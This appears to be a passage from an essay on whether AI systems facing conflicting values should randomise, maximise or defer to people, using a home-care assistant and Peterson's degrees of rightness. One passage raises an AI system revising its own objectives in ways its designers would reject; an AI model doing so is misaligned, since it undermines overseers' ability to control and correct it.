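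There is a complication if the degrees come from Peterson's theory. He counts an act as right with respect to an objective when no alternative does better on it, so an act's degree can depend on what else is available. Without the option of giving Alice 99 units and Bob 1, the 50–49 split would be best for wellbeing, and its degree might well rise. Its chance relative to the option of giving them nothing would then rise as well, although neither of those two options had changed. An agent could follow the proportional rule perfectly and still violate Luce's axiom. (The axiom also has trouble with near-copies of the same option, which matters most when an opponent can add options to the list.)

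A more basic question is whether the degrees represent anything beyond the order of the acts. Squaring the degrees in the home-care case changes 0.75, 0.6, 0.15 and 0 to 0.5625, 0.36, 0.0225 and 0. The acts keep their order, and D is still entirely wrong. If the degrees represent only this order, the new numbers are as good as the old ones. But the proportional chances change to about 60, 38 and 2 per cent, and the daughter's chance of hearing about the pills falls from one in ten to about one in forty.

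Using the proportional rule therefore requires believing that reminding the user is 1.25 times as right as telling the nurse, and not 1.56 times, which is the ratio after squaring. Softmax depends on the differences between degrees, so adding 0.1 to all of them would leave its probabilities unchanged, while doubling them all would change them. A maximising rule needs only the order of the acts, so A's degree could be anything above 0.6 without affecting what the assistant does.

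This relies heavily on numbers that Peterson himself qualifies with "perhaps" and "roughly speaking". Scoring "almost entirely right" as 0.9 instead of 0.99 lowers the proportional chance of the 50–49 split only from 49.7 to 47.4 per cent, which is tolerable. Imprecision matters more at the bottom of the scale. Someone who thinks that telling the daughter is "mostly wrong" might score it at 0.05 or at 0.3, and her chance of being told would then be 3.6 or 18.2 per cent.

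### Measuring similarity to clear cases

Peterson has also developed a geometric approach to ethics, which might supply better numbers. He applied it to AI in *The value alignment problem* (2019) and, with the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, in *How to measure value alignment in AI* (2024). The approach treats moral cases as points in a space, where the distance between two points represents how dissimilar the cases are. Some points are prototypes, clear cases where only one principle or concern is at stake. For example, if you can save a child's life without losing anything yourself, only morality is at stake, not self-interest.

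A new case belongs with the nearest prototype. Dividing the whole space this way produces a Voronoi diagram. Peterson includes one with five prototypes in *Ethics in the Gray Area*, where he uses the method for conflicts between sources of reasons, such as morality and self-interest. Grey areas arise because each source has several prototypes, so a case may be closer to self-interest if we compare one pair of prototypes and closer to morality if we compare another.

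A simplified example shows how this might yield a degree. Suppose that the only relevant dimension is how dangerous it is to skip the medication, from 0 to 10. Two clear cases for keeping a confidence are at 1 and 3, and two clear cases for telling someone are at 7 and 9. The user's case is at 4.5. There are four ways to pair a prototype for keeping the confidence with one for telling:

- 1 and 7: the case is closer to 7, so the assistant should tell someone
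- 1 and 9: the case is closer to 1, so it should keep the confidence
- 3 and 7: the case is closer to 3, so it should keep the confidence
- 3 and 9: the case is closer to 3, so it should keep the confidence

Three of the four pairs favour keeping the confidence, so we could call keeping it right to degree 0.75 and telling someone right to degree 0.25. These numbers are shares of a total, so it makes sense to say that one is three times the other, as the proportional rule requires. They also add up to 1, so we don't need to divide them by their sum to get probabilities.

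The degrees depend on which prototypes the designer chooses. If we add a clear case for telling someone at 5, there are six pairs. Both new pairs favour telling, so the degree for keeping the confidence drops to 0.5. Measuring the danger on another scale, such as one that gives more room to small risks, could also change the result. The designer still has to use judgement, but now to choose prototypes and distances instead of weights. That may still be an improvement, since people can probably agree more easily on clear cases than on numerical weights for health and privacy.

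A case's position in the space determines how right each act is, but not how often an assistant should choose it. An assistant that arrives at degrees of 0.75 for keeping a confidence and 0.25 for breaking it could keep the confidence three times out of four, or every time.

### Drawing an objective first

A designer who distrusts overall degrees of rightness can have the system randomise over objectives instead of acts. The system gives each objective a probability, draws one, and does whatever is best for that objective alone. It still needs weights for the objectives, but it never has to combine an act's rightness under each objective into an overall degree.

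In the home-care case, suppose that the designer has removed D and that the assistant draws health, privacy or freedom with a probability of one third each. Reminding the user (A) is best for privacy and for freedom, and telling the nurse (B) is best for health, so the assistant does A two thirds of the time and B one third of the time. It never tells the daughter, because that isn't best for any of the three. The method becomes dangerous if D, locking the doors, stays on the list. Everyone agrees that D is the one entirely wrong act, but it is probably the surest way to get the user to take the pills, so the assistant may do it whenever it draws health.

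Drawing an objective does even worse in Peterson's three-act example. Giving Alice 99 units and Bob 1 is best for wellbeing, because the total is 100, compared with 99 for the 50–49 split. Giving them both nothing is best for equality, because the split leaves a gap of one unit. The system therefore never chooses the split, whatever the weights, even though it is nearly best on both objectives and Peterson ranks it far above the other two acts. If the weights are equal, Alice can expect 49.5 units on average and Bob half a unit, so both would be better off if the system always chose the split.

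The proportional rule does better here because it works with overall degrees, and so gives the compromise the highest chance. But Alice and Bob still both get less on average than the compromise would give them. With chances of 49.7 per cent for the compromise and 25.1 per cent for each of the other acts, Alice's average is about 49.7 units and Bob's about 24.6. The argument that randomising is irrational starts from results like these.

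### Methods from voting theory

Drawing an objective first is what voting theorists call random dictatorship, in which everyone fills in a ballot and one ballot, drawn at random, decides. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem, which rules out a combined ranking that satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, because a random draw produces no combined ranking. One objective dictates each decision, but which one it is can vary from draw to draw.

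Maximal lotteries are a more sophisticated method from the same field. Germain Kreweras proposed them in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied them in detail in 1984. If objectives take the place of voters, the method starts by comparing the acts in pairs. For two acts *a* and *b*, let *M*(*a*, *b*) be the total weight of the objectives that favour *a* minus the total weight of those that favour *b*. A lottery *p* is maximal if

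sum over *a* of *p*(*a*) × *M*(*a*, *b*) ≥ 0 for every act *b*

In words, no act can beat the lottery on average. If one act wins every pairwise comparison, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1. In the home-care case without D, and with equal weights, privacy and freedom outvote health in favour of A each time, so the assistant always does A. Chance comes in when the comparisons go round in a circle. Suppose that three objectives rank the acts *x*, *y* and *z* as follows:

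- weight 0.40: *x*, then *y*, then *z*
- weight 0.35: *y*, then *z*, then *x*
- weight 0.25: *z*, then *x*, then *y*

Then *x* beats *y* by 0.65 to 0.35, a margin of 0.30. *y* beats *z* by a margin of 0.50, and *z* beats *x* by 0.20. The maximal lottery gives each act a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so *x* gets 50 per cent, *y* 20 per cent and *z* 30 per cent. Any other lottery would lose on average to at least one of the acts.

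The method uses only rankings, so it doesn't require measuring degrees of rightness, but it also ignores how close an act comes to being the best. In the three-act example, wellbeing and equality rank the acts in opposite orders. If one has greater weight, its ranking decides every comparison, and the method chooses its top-ranked act with certainty. If the weights are equal, every comparison is a tie and every lottery is maximal, including the one that always leaves Alice and Bob with nothing. The 50–49 split is only one unit short of the best total, but this doesn't affect the result in either case.

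In criticising Peterson's use of Arrow, Seidel raises a general worry about borrowing from voting theory in this way. A reasonable and democratic procedure may be enough for an election. But we also judge a moral theory by whether its verdicts fit our considered moral judgements, and a fair method of combining several theories may produce one that does worse than the best of them. The three-act example supports this worry. A draw that gives wellbeing and equality equal chances is fair to both objectives, but it leaves Alice and Bob, the people affected, much worse off.

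Proportional-chance voting comes from work on the related problem of moral uncertainty, in which a person thinks that some moral theory is correct but does not know which. In Peterson's gradualism, by contrast, an act can be partly right even for someone who has no doubts about morality, but similar solutions are natural for both problems. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, treats moral uncertainty as a voting problem when the theories only rank acts. Each theory gets votes in proportion to the person's confidence in it. For such cases the book favours the Borda rule, which scores an act by how many alternatives each theory ranks below and above it, and which involves no chance.

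In proportional-chance voting, each theory votes for an act, and the act's probability is its share of the votes. Suppose the home-care assistant is 60 per cent confident in a theory about consequences, which favours telling the nurse, and 40 per cent confident in a theory about duties, which favours keeping the secret. If both theories vote for the acts they favour, the assistant tells the nurse with 60 per cent probability. The arithmetic is the same as for drawing an objective first, but the weights are now the probabilities that the theories are true, rather than measures of the objectives' importance.

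In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a way to use such chances without choosing an act at random. He imagined a parliament in which each theory is represented by delegates, who bargain before they vote. If the delegates expected the majority to win, those of a theory with 51 per cent of the seats would have no reason to listen to anyone else. Bostrom therefore proposed that the delegates bargain as if each act's share of the votes were its probability of being chosen, even though the act with the most votes always wins.

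This solves the problem that defeats the simple draw in the case of Alice and Bob. Suppose that wellbeing and equality have equally many delegates, who expect a coin toss between the 99–1 split and nothing at all if they don't reach an agreement. The toss would yield 50 units of wellbeing on average, while the compromise guarantees 99. The average gap between Alice and Bob would be 49 units, against a gap of 1 in the compromise. Both sides have good reason to vote for the compromise, so it wins. The threat of a random draw leads them to compromise, even though no draw takes place. But this no longer resembles what Peterson advises, since the agent will always do the same thing in the same situation.

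The table below compares the rules in the home-care case and in the three-act example. The rows for drawing an objective and for maximal lotteries assume equal weights and leave out D. The last row uses confidence levels of 60 and 40 per cent for the home-care case. For the three-act example, it assumes that each theory ranks the acts by a single objective and that its vote goes to the top-ranked act.

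| Rule | Chances of A, B, C and D (%) | Chance of the 50–49 split (%) | Inclusive random rule? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100 | no | the order of the degrees |
| Equal chances | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3, 0 | 33.3 | yes | which degrees are above 0 |
| Proportional | 50, 40, 10, 0 | 49.7 | yes | ratios between degrees |
| Proportional, degrees squared | 59.5, 38.1, 2.4, 0 | 66.2 | yes | ratios between degrees and a reason for squaring them |
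| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 81.6, 18.2, 0.2, 0.05 | 98.5 | only if D is removed first | differences between degrees and a temperature |
| Drawing an objective first | 66.7, 33.3, 0, – | 0 | no | weights and the best act for each objective |
| Maximal lottery | 100, 0, 0, – | not determined | no | weights and a ranking for each objective |
| Proportional-chance voting | 40, 60, 0, 0 | 0 | no | confidence in each theory and the act it votes for |

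## The case for always choosing the best act, and the replies

In the home-care case, reminding the user and keeping the confidence (A) is right to degree 0.75, telling the nurse (B) to degree 0.6 and telling the daughter (C) to degree 0.15. Suppose that a random choice is worth the average of the acts it might select, weighted by their chances. The proportional rule is then worth

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.63

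Always doing A is worth 0.75, compared with about 0.72 for softmax at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.5 for equal chances. No other set of chances can do as well, because any probability given to B or C lowers the average.

Zollman finds the same reasoning in standard decision theory, where an agent has no reason to mix a worse option with a better one. If two acts tie for best, any mixture of them is as good as either, so a maximiser may choose between them at random but never has to.

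Icard states the condition more generally. A way of valuing lotteries is convex if a mixture of two options is never worth more than the average of their values. Under any convex valuation, some act is at least as good as every lottery. So anyone who thinks a random choice can be strictly better than every act has to explain why a lottery is sometimes worth more than the average of its possible results.

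Peterson could reply that it makes no sense to average degrees of rightness. But the proportional rule already treats the degrees as numbers with meaningful ratios. The maximiser can also make the argument without averages, using only the order of the acts. The draw never selects an act that is more right than A, and half the time it selects one that is less right.

The argument assumes that A ranks above B. If the two were incomparable, there would be no best act, and it would not be a mistake either to toss a coin between them or to just do A. C would still be worse than both.

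Peterson might also say that a random choice has its own moral status, since he thinks a partly right act is permissible only if the agent chooses it at random. We can then treat the lottery as another option and ask how right it is. If its degree of rightness is below 0.75, the assistant should do A. If its degree is 0.8, a maximiser will choose the lottery because it is the best option. The case for randomising therefore depends on a reason for giving the lottery the higher degree.

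In a thesis on how to weigh competing claims, Van Gils makes a related complaint about Peterson's "weighted force rule". Peterson proposed the rule in *Some Versions of the Number Problem Have No Solution* (2010), before he developed his full theory. Under the rule, each obligation has a force, and the agent chooses each alternative with a probability proportional to its force. Van Gils asks why an agent who knows the forces would not just choose the alternative with the greater force. He adds that dividing one force by the sum of both assumes a common scale, although Peterson introduced the rule for values that he thinks have no common scale.

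### Drawing again

Suppose the assistant follows the proportional rule and draws C, but has not yet told the daughter. Telling her is right to degree 0.15, while a new draw would be worth 0.63 on average, so the assistant seems to have a good reason to draw again. The same is true if it draws B, since 0.6 is slightly less than 0.63. Only A is worth more than another draw, so an assistant that draws again whenever this looks better will end up doing A every time.

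Zollman shows that this problem arises for anyone who strictly prefers a lottery to one of the acts in it. When they learn that the lottery has picked that act, they will think their situation has become worse. They would rather not know the result, and would rather run the lottery again.

Engineers can easily make the first draw final, but they would still need a reason to make the assistant carry out C when a better act is available. Peterson's 2010 rule did not provide one. Van Gils points out that Peterson let the agent ignore the result of the draw and follow one of the competing obligations instead, since none of the alternatives was entirely right or entirely wrong. Van Gils objects that such a rule hardly guides action.

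If two patients agree to toss a coin for the last dose of a drug, the winner has a claim to it afterwards, and tossing again would wrong the winner. The doctor therefore has a reason to stick to the result, but the assistant has no such reason when it draws C.

### When people compete for one good

The economist Peter Diamond described the best-known counterexample to the averaging argument in 1967. Two people have equal claims to an indivisible good. We can give it to the first person or toss a coin. The total benefit is the same either way, but the coin toss seems better because it gives the second person a chance. If so, the lottery is worth more than either of its results, and the valuation is not convex.

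Broome (1984) asks when fairness requires random selection and finds a utilitarian approach inadequate. According to Van Gils, Broome's later work treats a chance as a substitute for satisfying a claim that has to go unmet. If one person will die without help and another will lose a hand, fair chances might be 90 and 10 per cent. The chances depend on how strong each claim is, not on how many people have one. But Broome treats fairness as one value among others, and the good that a direct choice would do can outweigh it.

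Maximisers can accommodate Diamond's case by describing the results more fully. Going without the good after a fair toss is different from going without it because someone else simply received it. Once the description includes this difference, the toss may have the highest score. Zollman notes that the toss is then no longer a mixture of the original acts, because it leads to outcomes that neither act could produce. Peterson once made a similar maximiser's case for a lottery. In *The moral importance of selecting people randomly* (2008), he held that an act is right if and only if its outcome is optimal, and he favoured distributing scarce vaccine by lottery because he thought even an unrealised chance matters morally.

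How much fairness must count for a lottery to be better depends on how many fewer lives it saves on average and how many people a direct choice would treat unfairly. Van Gils discusses an argument by Iwao Hirose about a choice between saving 1,000 people and saving 1,001 others. A coin toss saves 1,000.5 people on average, half a life fewer than saving the larger group, but saving the larger group directly is unfair to 1,000 people. If each unfairness is as bad as losing *u* lives, the toss is better when *u* is above 0.0005 (0.5 divided by 1,000). With one person on one side and two on the other, the toss again saves half a life fewer on average, but a direct choice is unfair to only one person, so the toss is better only if *u* is above 0.5. Someone whose value for *u* lies between these figures should toss a coin in the large case and save the greater number in the small one.

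Peterson does not accept adding up unfairness across people, so he considers each person separately. In his 2010 treatment of the large case, being saved outright but unfairly is worth 1 − *u* to a person, and a fair toss is worth 0.5. If *u* is above 0.5, the toss is better for everyone, including those we would otherwise certainly have saved. Gertken, in *Mixed Feelings About Mixed Solutions* (2016), finds this implausible as a claim about what is good for a person. Hardly anyone would swap a certain rescue for a 50 per cent chance of survival because the rescue was unfair.

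Gertken also objects that Peterson can't explain why a lottery would be wrong when the numbers differ hugely. Suppose we can save either one person or a million, and the obligation to toss a coin has a force of 1 against 99 for the obligation to save more people. The weighted force rule then leads to a toss in one case out of a hundred, and so to a million deaths in one case out of two hundred, an average of 5,000 deaths per case. Peterson had written in 2009 that fairness is entirely outweighed when the choice is between ten people and a million, but his rule gives that result only if the force of fairness drops to exactly zero.

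Gertken accepts that lotteries may be right in some cases. His own proposal, which Van Gils sets out, is to count reasons. If the choice is between saving 1,000 people and saving 1,001, there are 1,001 reasons for saving the larger group. There are 2,000 reasons against, because each member of the smaller group has a claim to rescue and a claim to fair treatment. If the choice is between saving one person and saving 1,000, there are 1,000 reasons for saving the larger group and only two against. So a lottery may be right in the first case and wrong in the second. Gertken leaves open whether such a view can be fully worked out.

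He writes about whom to save rather than about partly right acts in general, but his point about extreme differences also applies to the inclusive random rule. The rule gives every act with a degree of rightness above zero some chance of being chosen, however much worse it is than the alternatives.

In this debate, the weighted lottery is most similar to the proportional rule. If we can save either one person or five, the lottery gives the one a 1/6 chance of being saved and the five a 5/6 chance. This saves about 4.3 people on average instead of five. Saunders (2009) argues in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases* that the main objections do not show such a lottery to be unfair. Even if he is right, those who run one still have to decide whether its fairness justifies saving, on average, two thirds of a person fewer.

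*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) applies the fairness argument to software that helps distribute jobs, welfare benefits or medicines. These goods are often too scarce for everyone who deserves them, and it is often unclear who deserves them most. In *Study*, an MIT EECS news article about the work, Jain asks whether it is fair always to favour the person with the stronger claim. According to the article, a fixed rule can keep excluding the same people and repeating the same mistake. The researchers use a weighted lottery with adjustable randomness.

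Suppose ten employers use the same model, and it always places one applicant just below the cut-off. A fixed rule would exclude her from all ten jobs. If each employer independently gave her a 10 per cent chance of an offer, she would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one. Other applicants would lose some of their chances, but the employers would give up little in quality if the model can't reliably tell those applicants apart from her.

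None of this transfers easily to the home-care assistant, because health, privacy and freedom are not people, and all three matter here for the sake of the same user. Nobody can complain on privacy's behalf if it loses every time. The daughter may have some claim to know about her parent's health, but a designer should weigh that claim directly, and it isn't obvious that a 10 per cent chance of a phone call satisfies it.

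Fairness also gives less support for random choice than we might expect when the options are to give Alice 99 units and Bob 1, to give Alice 50 and Bob 49, or to give them both nothing. A toss between the first option and its reverse would treat them equally, but the reverse isn't available. A toss between the available acts favours Alice or leaves both worse off than the 50–49 split. The fairness argument works for people with similar claims who could each have won, not for objectives as such.

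### Limits on averages

Chance can also be useful when nobody's claims are at stake. Suppose that one act is worth 10 but has a 20 per cent risk of a privacy breach, while another is worth 4 and has no risk. The system's operator requires the average risk to stay at or below 5 per cent. Always choosing the first act breaks this limit, so without chance the system is left with the second, worth 4. But it could choose the first act a quarter of the time. Its average risk would then be 0.25 × 20 = 5 per cent, exactly at the limit, and its average value would be

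0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5

The average is still below 10, the value of the best act. The lottery is the better choice only because the limit rules out choosing that act every time but allows a mixture that includes it.

Subtracting a penalty for risk from a single score cannot produce the same behaviour as a limit on risk. If the system subtracts 30 for each unit of risk, where a risk of 1 means a certain breach, the first act scores 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4 and ties with the second. With a slightly smaller penalty the system always chooses the first act, and with a slightly larger one it always chooses the second. At the tie every mixture has the same score, so the score does not favour a probability of one quarter over any other.

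The general problem is to choose probabilities *p*(*a*) that maximise the average value while keeping one or more other averages within their limits. These averages are all linear in the probabilities, so some optimal solution lies at a corner of the region that the limits allow. With *k* limits, a corner gives positive probability to at most *k* + 1 acts, so a problem with one limit never requires mixing more than two.

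A similar result holds for sequences of choices. In a constrained Markov decision process, an agent moves through a series of states, chooses an act in each, and must keep certain expected totals, such as total risk, within limits. If there are finitely many states and acts, and later results are discounted by a fixed factor at each step, then without limits some optimal policy never randomises. With *k* limits, the agent may have to randomise, but some optimal policy needs at most *k* acts in total beyond one per state.

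This is the clearest case in which randomising is strictly better, but it doesn't support the inclusive random rule. The limits, not degrees of rightness, determine the probabilities, and most partly right acts have no chance of being chosen.

Whether the argument applies also depends on what the limit is for. In 1,000 cases, the system would choose the risky act about 250 times and cause about 50 breaches. If the operator can deal with 50 breaches but not with 200, the limit should apply to the average risk. But once the system has drawn the risky act for a user, that user faces a 20 per cent risk, not 5. If the operator promised that no user would face more than 5 per cent, carrying out that act breaks the promise.

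### Hedging between values

Zollman describes a traveller who must choose between a short trip, which leaves more time with his family, and a long one, which gets him there in time to give a talk that matters for his career. If only family counts, the short trip is worth 1 and the long one 0. If only career counts, the values are reversed. The traveller has no idea how to weigh the two, so he judges each option by its value under the least favourable weighting. Both trips then score 0. A coin toss between them scores higher because it is worth 0.5 under every weighting.

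This comes closer to what Peterson needs, since it starts from values with no agreed way to trade one off against another. It also shows how a lottery can look better than a compromise. If three acts score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two objectives, a fair coin toss between the first and third averages (5, 5), which is higher than the second act's score on both objectives.

But the advantage disappears once the coin lands. One objective then gets 10 and the other gets nothing, whereas the middle act guarantees 4 for each. The toss is better if we average each objective's payoffs before looking for the worst-off objective, but the middle act is better if we look at what the worst-off objective gets after the toss. The traveller has the same problem. Zollman says he would prefer a friend to toss the coin, so that he doesn't learn the result. A home-care assistant can't avoid the result this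 way, because it has to carry out the chosen act and its user has to live with the consequences.

In *Deliberately Stochastic* (2019), the economists Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger, Pietro Ortoleva and Gil Riella give a formal theory of this kind of behaviour. They assume that a person has preferences over lotteries and chooses the mixture of the available options that she likes best. Her choices vary because she may prefer a mixture to any single option. She hedges, as an investor does by holding shares that rise at different times.

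The theory has the surprising consequence that adding an option can raise the chance of an existing one. In a variant of Zollman's example, the traveller can choose between the short trip and a medium one worth 0.4 under every weighting. He takes the medium trip for certain, because any chance of the short trip lowers his score under the career weighting. If we also offer him the long trip, he switches to a toss between short and long, which scores 0.5, and the chance of the short trip rises from 0 to 50 per cent. Under the proportional rule, with fixed degrees, a new option can only lower the chances of the existing ones. So even if hedging is reasonable, it is not a reason for proportional chances.

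Experiments such as the 2017 study by Agranov and Ortoleva suggest that many people like to mix. In *Stable Randomisation* (2023), Marina Agranov, Paul Healy and Kirby Nielsen tested whether this is a stable trait. They gave participants twenty copies of the same choice at once, both in games and in individual decisions, so that anyone who wished to mix could answer some copies differently from others. Those who mixed in one setting tended to mix in others. Hedging would also fit the link Manghi and her co-authors found between varying answers and conflicting features of the options.

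However, people also mix when doing so clearly gives worse results. If a light is red 75 per cent of the time and green otherwise, in no predictable order, the best strategy is to guess red every time, which is correct 75 per cent of the time. Psychologists have long known that many people guess red on only about three quarters of the trials, which makes them correct 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). A widespread preference for mixing is therefore poor evidence that mixing is right. The participants were also mostly choosing for themselves, while the assistant chooses for someone who may not share that preference.

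### Chance as a substitute for memory

Icard's main argument for randomising applies even to agents with ordinary preferences. He imagines an agent that watches a coin being tossed and has to guess whether it lands tails 1 per cent or 10 per cent of the time. The agent has only two memory states, one for each guess. Without randomising, its best strategy is to guess 1 per cent until it sees a tail and 10 per cent from then on. This strategy is right about 68 per cent of the time after 100 tosses but only about 57 per cent after 200, because a coin with either bias will eventually land tails.

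If the agent goes back from the second guess to the first with a probability of about 3 per cent whenever it sees heads, it will be right at least 77 per cent of the time for any number of tosses above a few dozen. The random step is a simple way to abandon a guess that later tosses do not support. The averaging argument fails here because no mixture of deterministic two-state agents can reproduce this behaviour.

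Another of his examples is closer to a choice between conflicting objectives. A driver will pass 35 stop signs, with a 10 per cent chance of a patrol officer at each. A ticket costs 20, and stopping *K* times costs 1.1 to the power *K*, because every stop adds to the wear on the car. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive through the other three, at an expected cost of about 27.1. A driver who forgets each sign after passing it can't follow this plan. Stopping every time would cost her 28.1, and never stopping would cost 71. If she drives through each sign with 10 per cent probability, her expected cost is about 27.4.

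So chance helps the forgetful driver, but memory would help her more, and a home-care assistant can store a count of its earlier choices in a few bytes. The driver is more like a group of ten thousand assistants that do not communicate, since none of them has a record of what the others have done. Even they could come close to the proportional rule's shares without using chance, if those with serial numbers ending in 0 to 4 always did A, those ending in 5 to 8 always did B and those ending in 9 always did C.

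Icard also gives a simpler reason to randomise. An agent that has no more time to think should take whichever option looks best, and sometimes that will be to randomise. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open when randomising should look best.

A possible reply is that varying its choices helps an agent learn. Icard mentions an influential method in machine learning that chooses each option with a probability proportional to how good the agent expects it to be. A diner who follows it will usually order dishes she knows to be good but will also try others. An assistant that always reminds the user, by contrast, will never find out whether telling the nurse works better. But then the reason for telling the nurse is what the assistant might learn, not that telling her is partly right, and this reason gets weaker as the assistant learns more. On her last visit to the restaurant, the diner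 should order what she thinks is best. It is also questionable whether an assistant may experiment with its user's secrets.

### Taking turns, and what rare draws add up to

If the aim is to give each act its share over many cases, a fixed schedule does this more exactly than a random draw. In every ten cases, the assistant could do A five times, B four times and C once. After 1,000 cases it would have told exactly 100 daughters. Random draws would also give an expected number of 100, but the actual number could easily be anywhere from about 81 to 119. The difference is proportionally larger over ten cases, where random draws have a 35 per cent chance of never selecting C and a 26 per cent chance of selecting it at least twice.

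The same method can keep average risk within the limit, since the system can choose the risky act in every fourth case. It also works for Peterson's two canteens, where someone can eat at each one half the time by alternating between them instead of tossing a coin.

Taking turns is less suitable when each person should have a chance of a better act. A user who is tenth in the schedule has no such chance, even if the schedule is fair overall. Starting the schedule at a random point would solve this, but it reintroduces a single random draw. A schedule is also predictable, which could help someone exploit it.

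The averaging argument applies to both methods. In 1,000 cases, doing A every time gives a total of 750, while doing A, B and C in shares of 50, 40 and 10 per cent gives about 630, whether the acts are chosen by a schedule or by random draws. Half of the loss of 120 comes from the 400 cases of B, which lose 0.15 each, and half from the 100 cases of C, which lose 0.6 each.

These totals assume that the cases are separate. If the same user skips the pills every month and the assistant makes a new draw each time, the chance that the daughter hears about it within a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent, and the chance that the assistant keeps the secret all year is 0.5¹², or about one in 4,000. Privacy gets no further share once the assistant has told someone, because a disclosure cannot be reversed the next day as a choice of canteen can. To keep the original chances, a designer would have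 to make one draw for each user and stick to it. Half the users would then keep their secret, and one in ten would still have a daughter who knew, because of an act that the assistant rated as right to degree 0.15.

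## The case for asking a person or forbidding the act

An assistant that maximises and one that chooses by lottery would both decide what to do about the skipped pills without asking anyone. Many writers on AI think neither should. They argue that if health and privacy can't be measured on a common scale, the assistant should notice that the choice is hard and leave it to a person. Others want designers to rule out some acts in advance, such as locking the doors.

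### Noticing that a choice is hard

An assistant can refer its hard choices to a person only if it can tell which ones they are. As Wang argues, neither a weighted sum nor Pareto optimisation can identify them. Pareto optimisation can't separate incomparable options from equal ones. For example, someone might be exactly indifferent between a bag with more apples and a bag with more oranges. Neither bag beats the other on both fruits, so the method keeps both, just as it would if they were incomparable.

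Wang thinks this causes three problems for anyone trying to align AI systems with human values. The most serious is "blockage". Most accounts of human values include several values with no exact rate of exchange, so designers who use such an account have no single correct set of weights to build in. More research would not help, because experts could agree on every value with complete certainty and still find several sets of weights acceptable.

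Data about people's choices also become unreliable. A traveller who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it after long thought. If 55 of 100 carers kept a secret like the user's, a system trained on their choices would learn that keeping it is slightly better, even if most of them had found neither option better.

Wang also expects people to distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard. In Wang's example, we would think something was wrong with Jean-Paul Sartre's student if he had found it easy to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. This is the weakest of the three points because, as Wang concedes, people have long relied on ordinary software that finds nothing hard.

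Wang's remedy of using several scoring models builds on an idea of the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. On their account, two options are incomparable when it is permissible to prefer either one, so each model represents one permissible way of weighing the objectives. Suppose that reminding the user (A) scores 3 for health and 10 for privacy, telling the nurse (B) scores 8 and 4, and telling the daughter (C) scores 5 and 1. Four models then give these totals:

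| Weight on health | A: remind the user | B: tell the nurse | C: tell the daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 6.85 | 5.80 | 2.80 |
| 0.50 | 6.50 | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.55 | 6.15 | 6.20 | 3.20 |
| 0.60 | 5.80 | 6.40 | 3.40 |

The choice between A and B is hard because A ranks higher in two models and B ranks higher in the other two. Only a large improvement, such as adding 0.7 to A's totals, would settle it. But C ranks last in all four models, so even someone who accepts everything Wang says about hard choices has no reason here to give C any chance of being chosen, as the inclusive random rule does.

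The range of weights also determines how often the assistant asks for help. If it used only the models at 0.45 and 0.50, it would keep the confidence and never detect a difficulty.

Wang's argument is about systems that optimise over real options, such as the planner in a self-driving car. A home-care assistant would more likely run on a language model, which can explain at length why a choice is hard. Wang replies that such a model predicts text and does not weigh objectives of its own. It might learn to label hard choices as people do, but the data for this hardly exist, because few people distinguish incomparable options from equal ones or from cases where they are unsure. The point about data is stronger, because for referral it doesn't matter whether the assistant really deliberates, as long as it asks in the right cases.

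### Picking an option and resolving a choice

Wang sees three things a system could do once it has recognised a hard choice: defer to a person, pick arbitrarily, or resolve the choice itself. Resolving a hard choice means forming a preference where there was none, through deliberation that changes what the agent cares about. If Sartre's student had thought the matter through and decided to fight, he would have made himself a somewhat different person, whereas going to fight because of a coin toss would have left the choice unresolved.

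According to Wang, no current AI system can resolve hard choices the way people do. Some systems can modify their own rewards, but they follow higher-level rules that people wrote to serve the designers' purposes. It is also doubtful whether anyone should want a machine that resolves hard choices. A system that can revise its objectives may do so in ways its designers would reject, and its decisions would be even harder to explain.

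The remaining options are to defer to a person or to pick at random. Ruth Chang, whose notion of parity has shaped much of this debate, thinks that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for human input. Wang rejects this as a general rule, because a car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous, and many systems exist so that people don't have to make the decisions. Human review suits choices that are infrequent and can wait. For other choices, picking at random takes little time or effort and is perhaps fairer. Wang would accept a coin toss between Lisbon and Barcelona, though Chang would say that something counts against it even there.

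By Wang's definition, a weighted draw does not resolve the choice, because the assistant has no more of a preference after the draw than before. But the draw is not arbitrary in the way an even toss is, because the chances of 50, 40 and 10 per cent are based on reasons and would change if the drug were more dangerous. Only the last step, from the chances to a single act, is mere picking, since no reason determines which act is drawn.

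It is hard to find a basis for the chances given to each act. If A is right to degree 0.75 and B to degree 0.6, then A is more right and the choice was not hard in Wang's sense. If the two are incomparable, there is no ratio between them on which to base the chances. A designer could use the share of models that favour each act, which gives A and B 50 per cent each in the table. But adding a fifth model with a weight of 0.58 would change the shares to 40 and 60 per cent, although nothing about the user had changed. The shares are also not probabilities of being correct, since Wang's proposal assumes that no single set of weights is correct.

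Wang also worries that a random device partly releases an agent from having to answer for its choice, because it breaks the causal link between the agent's internal states and that choice. This matters for an AI system only if we can hold such systems accountable at all, and Wang notes that most philosophers seem to doubt that we can. But the people who set the chances can still be asked to defend them, for example to explain why one daughter in ten should hear about the pills.

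### Choices that people should make themselves

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, goes further than Wang, arguing that people should not delegate some choices even if they could. He follows Chang's view that when reasons don't settle a choice between two options, a person can create a new reason by committing to one of them. Someone who chooses without committing merely "drifts" into an option, which Goodman thinks is a serious failing when the ethical stakes are high.

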